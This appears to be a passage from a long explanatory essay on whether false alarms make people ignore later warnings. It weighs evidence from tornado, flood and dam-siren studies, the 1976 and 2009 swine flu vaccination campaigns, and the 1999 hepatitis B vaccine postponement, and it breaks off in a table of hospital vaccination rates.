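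The third possibility is confounding, which seems at least as likely as the others. Places with many brief, weak tornadoes, which are hard to forecast, will have high false alarm ratios, and their residents may shelter less because the local tornadoes are less dangerous. The weather service also counts a warning as false if it can't confirm that a tornado occurred. A tornado that crosses empty fields at night may leave no witnesses, so a thinly populated county could have a high ratio for reasons unrelated to the quality of its warnings. People there may also shelter less because they live further from a sturdy building. In both examples the actual ratio would predict behaviour and the perceived ratio wouldn't, which is the pattern Trainor and colleagues found.

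In surveys by Lim and colleagues, the actual false alarm ratio did not matter, but people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to have acted. Each 10-point increase in perceived false alarms, on a 0–100 scale, went with about 8% higher odds of having acted. People who thought the alerts were more accurate were also more likely to have acted, so respondents apparently did not see frequent false alarms and accurate alerts as opposites.

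People who follow the weather closely probably notice more false alarms and also shelter more, so the correlation between the two doesn't show that believing in false alarms makes people careful. Sheltering can also cause the perception, because a person who has spent an hour in a bathtub under a mattress will remember that no tornado came, while a person who slept through the warning won't. Lim and colleagues also mention a survey of Nebraska undergraduates by Jauernic and van den Broeke (2017), in which those who thought false alarms were more common were less likely to seek shelter. Because the direction of the correlation changes between samples, perceived false alarms are an unreliable measure of how false alarms affect behavior.

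### Hurricanes and floods

In *Crying Wolf*, a study of responses to repeated hurricane evacuation orders, Dow and Cutter (1998) did not find that false alarms made people more likely to stay at home the next time. A false hurricane alarm gives a family a stronger reason to stay at home than a false tornado alarm does, because evacuating may mean losing several days' wages and paying for petrol and a motel, rather than spending ten minutes in a cellar. Trainor and colleagues list the article among several in which earlier false alarms did not significantly affect the decision to take protective action.

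One likely reason is that people can see why a hurricane warning failed. They watch the storm approach for days, and if it turns away, they can see where it went, often because it caused damage elsewhere. The false alarm then looks like a near miss, which may make them more careful. People who shelter from a tornado that never forms usually see only bad weather.

Two recent studies of flooding in Japan reached different conclusions about perceived false alarms. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* surveyed 997 residents of the Kyushu region and compared their answers with each municipality's false alarm ratio. As in the American surveys, the actual ratio was not significantly related to the perceived one. But people who thought false alarms were more common were less likely to evacuate. This effect was weaker among people who responded to false alarms with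 positive emotions, such as feeling pleased or at ease.

*Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* studied 419 residents of Chiba Prefecture, which received a heavy rain warning for Tropical Storm Yun-yeung in 2023. To better separate cause from coincidence, the researchers estimated how likely each person was to think false alarms were common, given their other characteristics, and used these estimates to compare people who thought so with similar people who did not. They also used a machine-learning method called a causal forest to check whether this belief had a stronger effect in some groups. They found no significant effect on any type of protective action, and the effect did not differ much between groups.

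The Chiba method is better suited to the question, but it can adjust only for characteristics the survey recorded, and 419 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. The two groups also faced different decisions. Leaving home because of a flood is much more disruptive than most precautions against heavy rain, so doubts about a warning might matter more for evacuation. At most, the Kyushu result shows that sceptical people evacuate less. It doesn't show that false alarms made them sceptical, because their scepticism had no clear connection with the number of false alarms in their municipality.

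### The dam siren at Carnation

Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, lies below a 200-foot dam owned by the city of Seattle. In July 2020, a crew working on the warning system accidentally set off the town's siren and a loudspeaker announcement that the dam had failed. If the dam had failed, a wave up to 30 feet high could have reached the town in about an hour. Residents filled the roads, and one woman stuck in the traffic went home to wait for the water.

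Nautilus reports that seven more false alarms followed over the next four years. The mayor said he drove to the evacuation site when the siren sounded and found that nobody else was coming. The woman who had gone home to wait said she would still panic, but would now try to find out whether the alarm was real before leaving. The director of the town's senior centre reported the opposite effect, saying her staff now understood the evacuation procedure much better.

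These are a few people's accounts, and nobody counted how many residents left each time. Still, Carnation is probably the clearest case of a cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory. The siren had sounded eight false alarms and had never warned of a real dam failure. Each false alarm came from faulty equipment or an operator's mistake, not from a reasonable response to a sign of danger. Explaining the alarms honestly could not have restored confidence in the siren, because it would have meant admitting that the siren didn't work. The residents' doubts were sensible, but the dam was no safer than before.

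Tornado warnings are different because they usually accompany a real storm, and about one in four is followed by a tornado. Lim told Nautilus that people who are used to tornado alarms may respond quite differently from people who hear that a dam has burst.

### Why the findings conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted as a response. Lim and colleagues asked whether people had taken physical action, such as going to a safe place or collecting supplies. If false alarms mostly lead people to check before they shelter, this yes-or-no question will miss much of the effect. About 55% of their respondents agreed that after a false alarm they were more likely to look for more information before deciding what to do.

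That delay can be deadly. In the Georgia tornadoes that Demuth and colleagues studied, Adel had 19 minutes of official warning, but the warning for Albany came in the same minute as the tornado. Deaths caused by delay would show up in casualty figures even if everyone eventually acted. This could explain why Simmons and Sutter found a large effect and Lim and colleagues found none, but not why Trainor and colleagues found an effect on whether people acted at all.

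Another part comes from how a false alarm is defined. In 2007 the weather service began to issue tornado warnings for parts of counties instead of whole ones. Since then, a resident of a large county may have been outside the warned area for most of the county's recorded false alarms. Because the county's false alarm ratio is now a poor measure of what residents experienced, it tends to make any real effect look smaller. Simmons and Sutter's casualty data end in 2004, before this change, so the problem may have hidden an effect from Lim and colleagues that Simmons and Sutter could still detect.

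Residents also judge warnings by their own criteria. If a tornado strikes the far side of the warned area, the warning officially counts as a hit, but a family that saw only rain may remember it as a false alarm. Floods are easier to judge because everyone can see the river. Most of the Kyushu respondents counted a warning as correct if the river reached a hazardous level, overflowed or broke a levee, so some of them would accept a warning even if their own street stayed dry.

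It probably also matters whether people learn why a warning failed, which the US weather service doesn't tell them. In *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, Eaves, Dyer and Renwick argue, as Mackie does, that false alarms do little harm if people understand the basis for the warning. They recommend public reviews after each emergency, like the reports California requires.

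Their examples come from New Zealand. In April 2026 forecasters issued a red warning for the North Island because the remains of Cyclone Vaianu might be severe and had an uncertain track. Several councils declared emergencies, but one mayor refused and suggested the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. Later that year hundreds of people left their homes on the Wellington coast before a large swell. The waves were extreme, reaching about 10 metres at one buoy, but they did little damage on shore. Commentators then asked whether the authorities had overreacted.

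Neither episode shows that anyone ignored a later warning. The mayor complained about how readily officials declare emergencies, and a review of the forecast would not have addressed that. A review might have helped in Wellington by showing residents that the forecasters were right about the waves and that small differences in tide and coastline determine how much damage waves do. This is a guess, because none of the tornado or flood researchers compared people who received an explanation with people who did not.

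## The influenza alarms of 1976 and 2009

People protect themselves in an influenza pandemic mainly by accepting a new vaccine, which carries risks of its own. In 1976 the US government vaccinated millions of people against a pandemic that never came. In 2009 health authorities around the world warned of a pandemic that ended up killing far fewer people than they had feared.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

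In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey, came down with respiratory infections. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, then identified swine flu in him and three other recruits, according to *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg's 1978 report for the US health secretary. Blood tests showed that the virus had passed from person to person among more than 200 recruits (Sencer and Millar, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, 2006). Investigators found no cases in the surrounding towns.

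The 1976 virus resembled the one behind the 1918 influenza, the deadliest known to modern medicine, which experts linked to about 20 million deaths. Nobody under 50 had antibodies to the virus. Many specialists also believed, on thin evidence, that a pandemic occurred roughly every eleven years, and the last one had begun in 1968. For once there was time to make a vaccine before the next flu season, but manufacturers had to start soon because they grew vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, which would have stopped production for several months. A memo to the health secretary argued that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the entire population.

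The injections started late, on 1 October, partly because manufacturers would not release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover claims for side effects. More than 40 million people had the vaccine over the next ten weeks. Nobody detected the virus spreading, but the programme's monitors found what seemed to be more cases than usual of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis and is sometimes fatal. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December, and mass vaccination never resumed.

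The alarm was certainly false, but people still dispute whether the programme was an overreaction. Sencer and Millar accept that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate, but they argue that health officials should err towards doing too much when lives are at stake. Sencer is hardly neutral, since he directed the CDC at the time and lost his job over the affair. Neustadt and Fineberg think that officials trusted theories built on very little evidence, decided more in March than they had to, and made no plans to reconsider.

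The second criticism seems the strongest. Because of the roosters, officials had to decide early whether to make the vaccine, but they could have waited to decide whether to inject it. One member of the CDC's advisory committee proposed storing the vaccine until the virus reappeared. Officials feared that the flu would then spread faster than they could vaccinate people. That fear was reasonable in March but less so by the autumn, after months without another outbreak.

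### The supposed backlash

*Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions Relative to the 2009 H1N1* (Bangerter, Krings and colleagues, 2012) suggests that public mistrust of pandemic measures may go back partly to the 1976 campaign. But testing whether the programme put Americans off vaccination for years would require vaccination figures from before and after it, and the best-known account of the affair, by Neustadt and Fineberg, gives none. They thought the net effect on the general public seemed small, and perhaps even positive, because millions of people may have heard of flu vaccination for the first time. They added that "nobody has good information" on the matter.

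Even good figures on vaccination in the following year would be easy to misread. The programme doubled the level of vaccination among people at high risk from flu, so a return to normal would have looked like a collapse. If vaccination had fallen below its old level, people might have been avoiding the vaccine because it may have paralysed some recipients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, rather than ignoring a warning because the last one was false. The two motives would lead to different behaviour in a severe pandemic, because people who fear only the vaccine may still believe the government's warnings about the virus.

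The clearest after-effect was on officials. More than a year later, Neustadt and Fineberg found that when the people most involved talked about the programme, "cheeks flush, brows furrow, voices crack." A false alarm could therefore weaken later caution by making officials reluctant to warn, even if the public would have listened. Caution did not weaken immediately. When an ordinary strain of flu broke out in a Miami nursing home in January 1977, the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, released flu vaccine for people at high risk within weeks, though only after much debate.

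### Why people called the 2009 response excessive

A new H1N1 influenza virus, again called swine flu, appeared in Mexico in early 2009. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic in June, the first in about forty years. *Learning to trust flu shots* (Maurer and Harris, 2015) cites CDC estimates of between 8,870 and 18,300 deaths in the United States over the following year. Ordinary flu had killed between about 3,300 and 48,600 Americans a year in the previous three decades. The new virus harmed younger people more than ordinary flu does, but its overall death toll was within that range.

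Whether the 2009 pandemic warning was a false alarm depends on what people thought it meant. The WHO used "pandemic" to mean that a new virus was spreading around the world, and by that definition the warning was correct. But many people understood a pandemic to be frightening and severe as well as widespread, and for them the predicted event never happened.

Governments had meanwhile ordered millions of doses of vaccine, but many arrived after the main waves of infection had peaked, and many countries were left with large unused stocks. Taylor, Stevens and colleagues (2012), in *Crying wolf?*, describe the accusations of exaggeration that followed and the reply that nobody knew at first how deadly or infectious the virus was. Vaccine takes months to make, so a government that waited to find out would have had none if the virus had proved deadly.

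This is a good defence of ordering the vaccine, but a weaker one of urging people to take it months later. Ludolph, Nobile and colleagues (2015) point out in *H1N1 influenza pandemic in Italy revisited* that by the time the vaccine arrived in the autumn, the early mortality estimates were clearly wrong. Maurer and Harris reply in effect that the danger was still uncertain, because a third wave was possible. Both can be right, since the risk was lower than officials had feared in April, but they could not yet be sure it would stay low.

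Uncertainty about how severe the pandemic would be also doesn't justify everything people complained about. *Vaccine hesitancy among general practitioners in Southern France and their reluctant trust* lists what angered people about the French campaign, including its cost, secrecy about the purchase of vaccines, and advisers with conflicts of interest. The secrecy and the conflicts of interest would have been fair complaints even if the pandemic had killed millions.

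Long before they could have known how the 2009 pandemic would turn out, many people thought the alarm was exaggerated. Rubin, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *Who is sceptical about emerging public health threats?*, analysed 39 telephone surveys of 42,420 people in the United Kingdom between May 2009 and February 2010. About 55% agreed that "too much fuss" was being made about swine flu. This belief was already common in the first surveys, before anyone in the country had died of the disease. It became somewhat less common around the summer and winter peaks of infection but persisted throughout.

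This early scepticism can't have resulted from the 2009 alarm proving excessive. It could be a cry-wolf effect of an earlier alarm, and Bangerter and colleagues suggest that the bird flu scare of 2005–2006 may have contributed to the mistrust. If people already doubted the warnings in May 2009, low vaccination that autumn doesn't show that the false alarm made them less willing to be vaccinated.

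### Before and after in New South Wales

Taylor and colleagues had survey data from before the pandemic. In early 2007, interviewers telephoned 2,081 residents of New South Wales, Australia, and asked them about a possible influenza pandemic. Between October 2009 and February 2010, they asked another 2,038 residents the same questions. The table shows the percentage who gave one of the two strongest answers out of five.

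| | 2007 | 2010 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Thought a pandemic was likely | 14.9% | 42.8% |
| Were concerned that it would affect them or their family | 45.5% | 32.5% |
| Were willing to have a vaccine | 75.4% | 64.6% |
| Were willing to isolate themselves | 70.2% | 67.9% |
| Were willing to wear a face mask | 59.9% | 56.9% |

People came to think a pandemic much more likely but worried about it less. Both changes make sense, because they had just learned that pandemics do happen and that one can be mild. Anyone who had taken "pandemic" to mean a repeat of 1918 would have been right to worry less about the prospect of one.

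Lower concern can explain only a small part of the fall in willingness to have a vaccine. The odds ratios that Taylor and colleagues report imply that in 2007 about 85% of people concerned about a pandemic and 68% of the others were willing, a gap of 17 points. A 13-point fall in the share of concerned people would by itself have lowered overall willingness by about 2 points (0.13 × 17), but willingness fell by 11. By the second survey, it had dropped in both groups, to about 77% among concerned people and 59% among the others.

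The same calculation predicts falls of about 2 points each for isolation and masks, and the actual falls were 2.3 and 3.0 points. These figures are rough, and changes this small could easily be due to chance. Only the fall for masks was statistically significant, and only after adjusting for other differences between the samples. But the pattern fits a simple explanation, that people felt slightly less need for every precaution and had a separate objection to the vaccine. It fits much less well with a general collapse of trust in health authorities, which should have made people less willing to isolate when told to.

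The timing of the second survey could explain the objection. It began shortly after the new vaccine became available, and the Australian media questioned the vaccine's safety both before and during the interviews. The survey therefore can't show whether people were still reluctant two years later, or whether they would have been as reluctant if the pandemic had been equally mild but the vaccine uncontroversial.

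Respondents were also reporting intentions, which are a poor guide to vaccination. In a survey before the pandemic vaccine became available, 55% of Australians said they would have it, but only about 18% did. So the 11-point fall could mean anything from a large change in future behaviour to hardly any.

### What the French turned against

France is a better test, because its campaign went badly, the public argument was fierce, and researchers have several measures of what people did in later years. The health insurance fund invited the whole insured population to have the vaccine free at special centres, starting with priority groups. *Inadequate influenza A(H1N1)2009 vaccination coverage among the general population and at-risk groups* (Guthmann, Bone and colleagues, 2010) reports, from a central database, that 7.9% had the vaccine. The rate was about 23% among pregnant women, but only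 7.6% among people aged 65 or over, who are used to having a flu vaccine every winter.

Guthmann and colleagues think the low figures probably reflect the controversy over the vaccine, the way the government organised the campaign and the public's view that the flu was not very dangerous. The campaign's organisation may have mattered a lot, because the ministry sent people to vaccination centres instead of their own doctors, and many family doctors felt left out. Someone who would have accepted an injection during a routine appointment may not have made a special trip for it.

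Peretti-Watel, Verger and colleagues (2013), in *Dramatic change in public attitudes towards vaccination during the 2009 influenza A(H1N1)*, compared three national telephone surveys of people aged 18 to 75. The share with an unfavourable view of vaccination in general rose from 8.5% in 2000 and 9.6% in 2005 to 38.2% in the 2010 survey, which ran from October 2009 to June 2010.

That looks like a disaster for vaccination as a whole, but most of it probably wasn't. Interviewers also asked people which vaccines they opposed. Peretti-Watel and colleagues give the answers as percentages of the people with unfavourable views, a group that was four times as large in 2010 as in 2005. Converting them into percentages of everyone surveyed gives a different impression:

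| Share of everyone surveyed | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable to vaccination in general | 8.5% | 9.6% | 38.2% |
| Unfavourable, and opposed to all vaccines | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Unfavourable, and named the H1N1 vaccine | – | – | 19.1% |
| Unfavourable, and named the seasonal flu vaccine | 2.0% | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| Unfavourable, and named the hepatitis B vaccine | 2.0% | 3.6% | 4.6% |
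| Unfavourable, and named the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Opposition to all vaccines was no more common in 2010 than in 2000, and opposition to the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine had not changed. Objections to the seasonal flu vaccine roughly doubled, though from a low level. So there was some spillover from the pandemic vaccine to the seasonal one, the most similar vaccine, but no sign of any to the measles vaccine. These figures are approximate, and people had to name vaccines without being shown a list, so someone angry about the H1N1 vaccine may not have thought to mention another.

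Parents' reports about their children support this reading. In 2005, the odds of having a child who had missed the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine were about six times as high for parents with unfavourable views as for other parents. In 2010, they were only about 1.5 times as high. Most of the new sceptics had presumably vaccinated their children like other parents, and many of those vaccinations would have happened before the pandemic.

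Opinion also began to recover quickly. The unfavourable share rose from 31% in October 2009 to 40–41% in December and January, when the French media sharply criticised the authorities for exaggerating the threat, and was back at 31% in June. That was still three times the 2005 figure. Nobody asked the question between 2005 and October 2009, so it's impossible to say how much of the increase since 2005 came before the pandemic. Some of it may have come over the summer of 2009, since the argument over the pandemic's seriousness and the vaccine orders had begun in July.

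### Seasonal flu vaccination in France after 2009

If the alarm made people less careful in general, fewer of them should have had the seasonal flu vaccine in later winters. Three research teams tested this in France, and each got a different answer.

| Data | People covered | Result for the winter of 2010–11 |
|---|---|---|
| National telephone survey, January 2011 | Groups that the state urges to have the vaccine | No significant fall |
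| CoPanFlu cohort, 1,451 people | General population | Fall among people at no special risk, no significant change in the target groups |
| Health insurance records | About 11.5 million people in the target groups | Fall from about 60% to 50% |

*Influenza vaccination coverage one year after the A(H1N1) influenza pandemic, France, 2010-2011* (2011) reports a telephone survey and concludes that the controversy did not seem to have reduced seasonal vaccination. Santé publique France's *2011 Vaccination Coverage Survey* puts coverage at 61% among people aged 65 or over and about 47% among younger people with a relevant illness.

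Using insurance records, Tuppin, Choukroun and colleagues (2011) found in *Vaccination against seasonal influenza in France in 2010 and 2011* that coverage fell from 63.3% in 2009 to 53.8% in 2010 among people aged 65 or over, and from 40.3% to 31.6% among younger people at risk. Overall coverage had been close to 60% in each of the previous three years, so the drop was not just the end of a temporary rise in 2009. About 1.1 million fewer people had the vaccine.

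The insurance records are more trustworthy. Insurers count vaccinations without relying on anyone's memory, and the target population was so large that chance can't explain a ten-point fall. Telephone surveys tend to overstate vaccination because people who agree to an interview are more likely to follow health advice, and some of them misremember. For example, *Attitudes of the General Public and General Practitioners in Five Countries* (Blank, Bonnelye and colleagues, 2012) reports that 12% of French adults surveyed by telephone said they had had the pandemic vaccine, whereas the central database recorded it for 7.9% of the whole population.

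If overstatement were the same every year, it would not by itself hide a fall in vaccination. But people who stop having a vaccine may still say they usually have it, or may not answer surveys. A survey can also be too small to detect a fall. If interviewers reached 200 people over 65 in each of two years, chance alone could produce a difference of almost ten percentage points, so a real fall of nine points might not be statistically significant.

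The CoPanFlu researchers tracked vaccination from 2006–07 to 2011–12, and their findings conflict less with the insurance records than they first appear to. Their clearest result concerned people the insurance scheme didn't target, especially those aged 15–24 and 45–64, who were the most likely to give up vaccination. The cohort had only 1,451 people, few of them at high risk, and the researchers accepted that some of the target groups might also have been affected. People at low risk would probably lapse most easily, since they have the least to lose by skipping a year.

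Seasonal vaccination in France very probably fell after the pandemic. It is harder to show that the alarm caused the fall, because everyone in France lived through the same controversy and there is no unexposed comparison group. The pandemic episode is still the most likely explanation, because the drop was abrupt and came in the first winter after the campaign, and attitudes to the seasonal vaccine had worsened in the same period.

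Vaccination also stayed low even as opinion recovered. Coverage in the target groups was 51% in the winter of 2011–12, hardly better than the year before. One possible reason is that flu vaccination is a yearly habit, and a person who skips it once in anger may not go back to it when the anger fades. Tuppin and colleagues found that people who had the vaccine in 2009 but not in 2010 tended to be younger and to see doctors less often, so they would have had fewer reminders to start again.

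France may not be typical. In the Canadian province of Nova Scotia, *Evaluation of the impact of immunization policies, including the addition of pharmacists* reports that seasonal flu vaccination coverage rose slightly in 2010–11, from 36.4% to 38%, then fell over the next two years. But the province had just made the vaccine free for everyone, which could have hidden a backlash. The pandemic could also have encouraged vaccination, as the evaluation suggests.

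### People who had the vaccine in 2009

In the Netherlands, patients who obeyed the excessive alarm of 2009 were more likely than others to be vaccinated against flu in the next two years, though they might have been expected to resent an injection that seemed unnecessary afterwards. Tacken, Jansen and colleagues (2013), in *Pandemic influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 improves vaccination routine in subsequent years*, examined the records of about 42,000 patients at risk from flu in 40 family practices. Compared with other patients, those who had the pandemic vaccine in 2009 had six times the odds of having a flu vaccine in 2010 and 5.5 times the odds in 2011.

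The figures don't show that the pandemic vaccine made people more willing to have later ones, although the title suggests it did. Patients who like vaccines will accept them in 2009 and again in 2010, even if the first injection doesn't change their attitude. Suppose that 500 keen patients have an 80% chance of accepting a flu vaccine each year, that 500 reluctant ones have a 20% chance, and that these chances never change. In the first year, 400 keen patients and 100 reluctant ones accept. Of these 500, 340 (68%) accept again the next year, compared with 160 (32%) of the 500 who refused the first time. Those who accepted the first vaccine therefore have 4.5 times the odds of accepting the second, although the first had no effect on anybody.

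Several details suggest that this kind of selection explains much of the Dutch result. Having the *seasonal* vaccine in 2009 predicted vaccination in 2010 much more strongly, with about 14 times the odds, as expected if getting either vaccine mostly reflects a habit of getting flu vaccines every year. In France, Vaux, van Cauteren and colleagues (2011) similarly found that people who had the seasonal vaccine had seven times the odds of having the pandemic one. Tacken and colleagues conclude that the events of 2009 confirmed people's existing behaviour and did not change it.

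Habit could still play a part, and Maurer and Harris devised a test for it. US officials recommended the seasonal vaccine mainly for older people and others at risk, but aimed the pandemic vaccine mostly at younger people. Officials had therefore strongly encouraged some Americans to get the seasonal vaccine in earlier years, but did not encourage them to get the pandemic vaccine. If those people were still more likely to get the pandemic vaccine, after adjusting for age, health and other factors, their earlier vaccinations could be the reason.

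The researchers found this effect, and it was large. People with experience of the seasonal vaccine also thought the pandemic vaccine safer. The method relies on the assumption that a past recommendation affects the later decision only through past vaccination, which may not be quite true. A doctor who has recommended the flu vaccine to a patient for years may well recommend a new one too, regardless of the official list. But if the result is even roughly right, it makes the lapse in France more worrying, because each person who stops having the seasonal vaccine may also be less willing to have the next pandemic vaccine.

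This evidence does not measure a cry-wolf effect directly, because the people who refused the vaccine in 2009 had heard the same alarm as those who accepted it. The Dutch records mainly rule out a backlash in which large numbers of vaccinated people felt tricked and gave up on flu vaccines, since that would have made the link between the two years much weaker.

### "Too much fuss" and the reasons for refusing

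People who thought the danger was exaggerated were less likely to accept the vaccine. Han, Michie and colleagues (2016), in *Predictors of influenza vaccine uptake during the 2009/10 influenza A H1N1v*, studied 1,320 people in the United Kingdom whose family doctor had offered them the vaccine. Those who agreed that there was "too much fuss" about swine flu were more likely to have refused it, even after adjustment for age, sex, health and other characteristics.

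These people may have refused the vaccine because they thought the danger was exaggerated, but most had already decided by the time they were interviewed, and someone who has turned down a vaccine has a motive to say it wasn't needed. Their scepticism also concerned the current pandemic, not a later one. It shows how an alarm can fail at the time, which may have little to do with how a false alarm affects people's response to the next warning.

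As with the storm siren, people may refuse a vaccine because they have lost trust in the authorities or because they think the danger is small. They may also fear the vaccine itself, but that fear need not stop them from isolating or wearing a mask.

Many people in the United Kingdom feared the vaccine or saw little danger in swine flu. Han and colleagues asked 396 people who had not had the vaccine and were unlikely to have it for their main reason. About 26% said that they doubted its safety or that it needed more testing, and 24% said they were healthy and not very worried about swine flu. These were by far the most common reasons. Two measures of trust, how well prepared people thought the government was and how satisfied they were with the information available, made no difference to whether they had the vaccine. But both are poor measures, because a person can think that the government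 has prepared well and still suspect its motives.

The evidence that trust fell is better. Bangerter and colleagues sent questionnaires to the same 602 people in Switzerland in spring 2009 and spring 2010, so the decline they found can't be due to a different sample. Trust fell in nearly every institution the survey covered, and most in the WHO, the pharmaceutical industry and medical organisations. However, the study did not measure whether those who lost trust took fewer precautions afterwards.

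In late 2012, long after the controversy had died down, Ludolph and colleagues looked for a link between people's views of the 2009 response and their willingness to be vaccinated in a future pandemic. They interviewed 140 people in the waiting room of a city office in Milan and asked what they would do if they heard news of another influenza pandemic. Forty per cent said they would get vaccinated, although only 3.1% of the sample had done so in 2009. Willingness was much higher among those who usually or sometimes had the seasonal vaccine, and among those who had thought that swine flu could kill them. How people rated the authorities' performance in 2009 had no significant effect, and Ludolph and colleagues conclude that the handling of the pandemic did no lasting harm.

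That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Only about 18 people rated the authorities' performance as inadequate, and about 15 of them (83%) said they would not have a vaccine next time, compared with about 60% of everyone else. The difference could be due to chance, or it could be a substantial effect that the survey was too small to detect. *How populist-aligned views affect receipt of non-COVID-19-related public health interventions*, a review of earlier research, describes a survey of 1,010 Italian adults in early 2010 in which people who trusted the institutional response were significantly more likely to accept the H1N1 vaccine. The 40% figure may also be unreliable, because doctors conducted the interviews face to face and few people like to tell a doctor that they'd refuse a vaccine.

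Fear of the vaccine is also hard to separate from a low opinion of the flu's danger, because people weigh one against the other. In interviews for *Determinants of Refusal of A/H1N1 Pandemic Vaccination in a High Risk Population*, French patients who were at high risk but refused the vaccine said they had compared the risks of a new vaccine with those of a flu that seemed harmless. *Low Acceptability of A/H1N1 Pandemic Vaccination in French Adult Population* reports that the 13% of respondents who knew of a case close to them were more willing to be vaccinated. Having seen the disease probably made the vaccine's risks look smaller to them.

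The same comparison between the vaccine's risk and its protection decided the outcome of the American programme in 1976. Sencer and Millar argue that if swine flu had been spreading, the small apparent risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome would have seemed trivial beside the protection. Without the flu, people saw only the side effects. Any false alarm that leads to vaccination will have this problem, because the vaccine's side effects appear whether or not the disease does. Siren tests and evacuation drills are annoying, but they don't give people reason to think that taking shelter is itself harmful.

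Many of the people who refused vaccination in 2009 should therefore accept a vaccine against a more dangerous virus. In Milan, 57% of people who had thought swine flu could kill them were willing to have a vaccine next time, compared with 28% of the others. But a severe pandemic may look much like a mild one in its first weeks, before anybody knows how many people it will kill. Taylor and colleagues worry most about that period, when officials have to ask for precautions with only a warning to justify them.

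## Vaccinations suspended as a precaution in 1999 and 2021

Some alarms are about the safety measure itself. In July 1999 American doctors and health officials postponed a vaccine for newborns because it contained mercury. In the spring of 2021 many governments suspended COVID-19 vaccines because a few recipients had developed dangerous blood clots. Such an alarm deliberately reduces protection, so it does lasting harm only if protection stays low after the authorities withdraw the alarm. The American swine flu programme of 1976 provides no evidence on whether protection recovers, because officials never resumed mass vaccination.

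### Why doctors postponed the hepatitis B vaccine

Hepatitis B is a virus that attacks the liver, and a mother can pass it to her baby during birth. According to the CDC's *Availability of Hepatitis B Vaccine That Does Not Contain Thimerosal* (1999), about 90% of babies infected this way become chronically infected, and about 25% of those die early of liver disease. The infection therefore eventually kills more than one in five babies who catch it at birth. A dose of vaccine soon after birth can prevent infection. The CDC had recommended vaccinating all newborns since 1991, partly because doctors had found it hard to identify the babies at risk.

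The vaccine contained thiomersal (thimerosal in the United States), a preservative that contains mercury. In 1999 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that some infants could receive more mercury from their vaccines in six months than one of three federal guidelines allowed. The guidelines were for methylmercury, but the body turns thiomersal into ethylmercury, a different compound, and nobody knew whether the same limit made sense for it.

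In July 1999 the American Academy of Pediatrics and the US Public Health Service issued a joint statement, which CDC's *Thimerosal in Vaccines* gives in full. They had no evidence that the mercury in thiomersal had harmed anyone, and they thought leaving children unvaccinated was far more dangerous, but they still wanted manufacturers to remove thiomersal as soon as possible "because any potential risk is of concern". In the meantime, doctors could postpone a baby's first hepatitis B dose from birth until 2 to 6 months of age if the mother had tested negative for the virus. Babies whose mothers had tested positive or had not been tested were still supposed to get the vaccine at birth.

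With hindsight, the alarm looks false. *History in vaccines* reports that a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded in 2004 that the evidence suggested vaccines containing thiomersal did not cause autism. Whether the postponement was an overreaction in July 1999 is less clear. In theory it would do little harm, since it applied only to babies at low risk, who would get the vaccine a few months later. But that depended on hospitals postponing the vaccine for the right babies and returning to the old routine when told to.

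### Babies left unprotected by mistake

Many hospitals did not apply the postponement as written. In August 1999 health departments surveyed 977 hospitals. Among the 574 that knew of the statement and had routinely vaccinated all newborns, 46% had stopped doing so for babies at low risk, as the statement allowed. Another 9% had stopped routinely vaccinating any newborns. In those hospitals, even the baby of an infected mother would usually get the vaccine only if a doctor ordered it.

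In Oregon hospital records of about 16,500 births, Corwith-Jensen, Thomas and colleagues (2002), in *Reductions in hepatitis B (HB) vaccine coverage for infants*, found 147 babies whose mothers had not been tested. Before the statement, 47 of 59 such babies (80%) got the vaccine before going home. In the months just after it, 2 of 45 (4%) did, even though the statement had explicitly left the advice for these babies unchanged. The numbers are small, but chance can't plausibly explain a fall that large.

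At least one baby died. CDC's 2001 report *Impact of the 1999 AAP/USPHS Joint Statement on Thimerosal in Vaccines* describes a girl in Michigan whose mother had hepatitis B. The hospital had stopped routinely vaccinating newborns, and the girl did not get the vaccine. She died of liver failure at three months, which routine vaccination would probably have prevented.

Vaccinating every newborn protects babies even when a test result is missing or wrong. If a hospital vaccinates only the babies at risk, each baby's protection depends on someone reading the mother's records correctly. The joint statement's cost estimate in effect assumed that hospitals would do this well at a few weeks' notice.

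### How many hospitals went back

The FDA approved a thiomersal-free hepatitis B vaccine on 27 August 1999, and the CDC told hospitals in September to resume vaccinating all newborns immediately. The official postponement had lasted little more than two months.

Many hospitals did not resume vaccinating newborns. In a preliminary national survey in the 2001 report, the share with a written policy of vaccinating newborns fell from 85% before the statement to 34% afterwards, and 67% of 88 hospitals had not reinstated theirs. In Wisconsin, the share with such a policy fell from 81% to 10% after the statement. By March 2000, six months after the CDC's instruction, hospitals with a policy accounted for 43% of the state's births, down from 84% originally.

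*Hepatitis B Vaccination Practices in Hospital Newborn Nurseries* (Clark, 2001) reports a much smaller lasting decline, based on telephone interviews with staff at 773 hospitals. *Variation in hepatitis B immunization coverage rates associated with provider practices* (Lin, Kleinman and colleagues, 2006) reports a larger one, based on the vaccination records of two big healthcare providers (groups D and E in the paper).

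| Source | Measure | Before July 1999 | During the postponement | After the CDC told hospitals to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC, national survey | Hospitals with a written policy | 85% | – | 34% |
| Clark | Hospitals vaccinating all low-risk newborns | 47% | Almost none | 39% |
| Lin and colleagues, group D | Babies vaccinated in their first week | 90% | 13% | 11% |
| Lin and colleagues, group E | Babies vaccinated in their first week | 89% | 13% | 9% |
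| Corwith-Jensen and colleagues | Babies of untested mothers vaccinated before going home | 80% | 4% | 51% |

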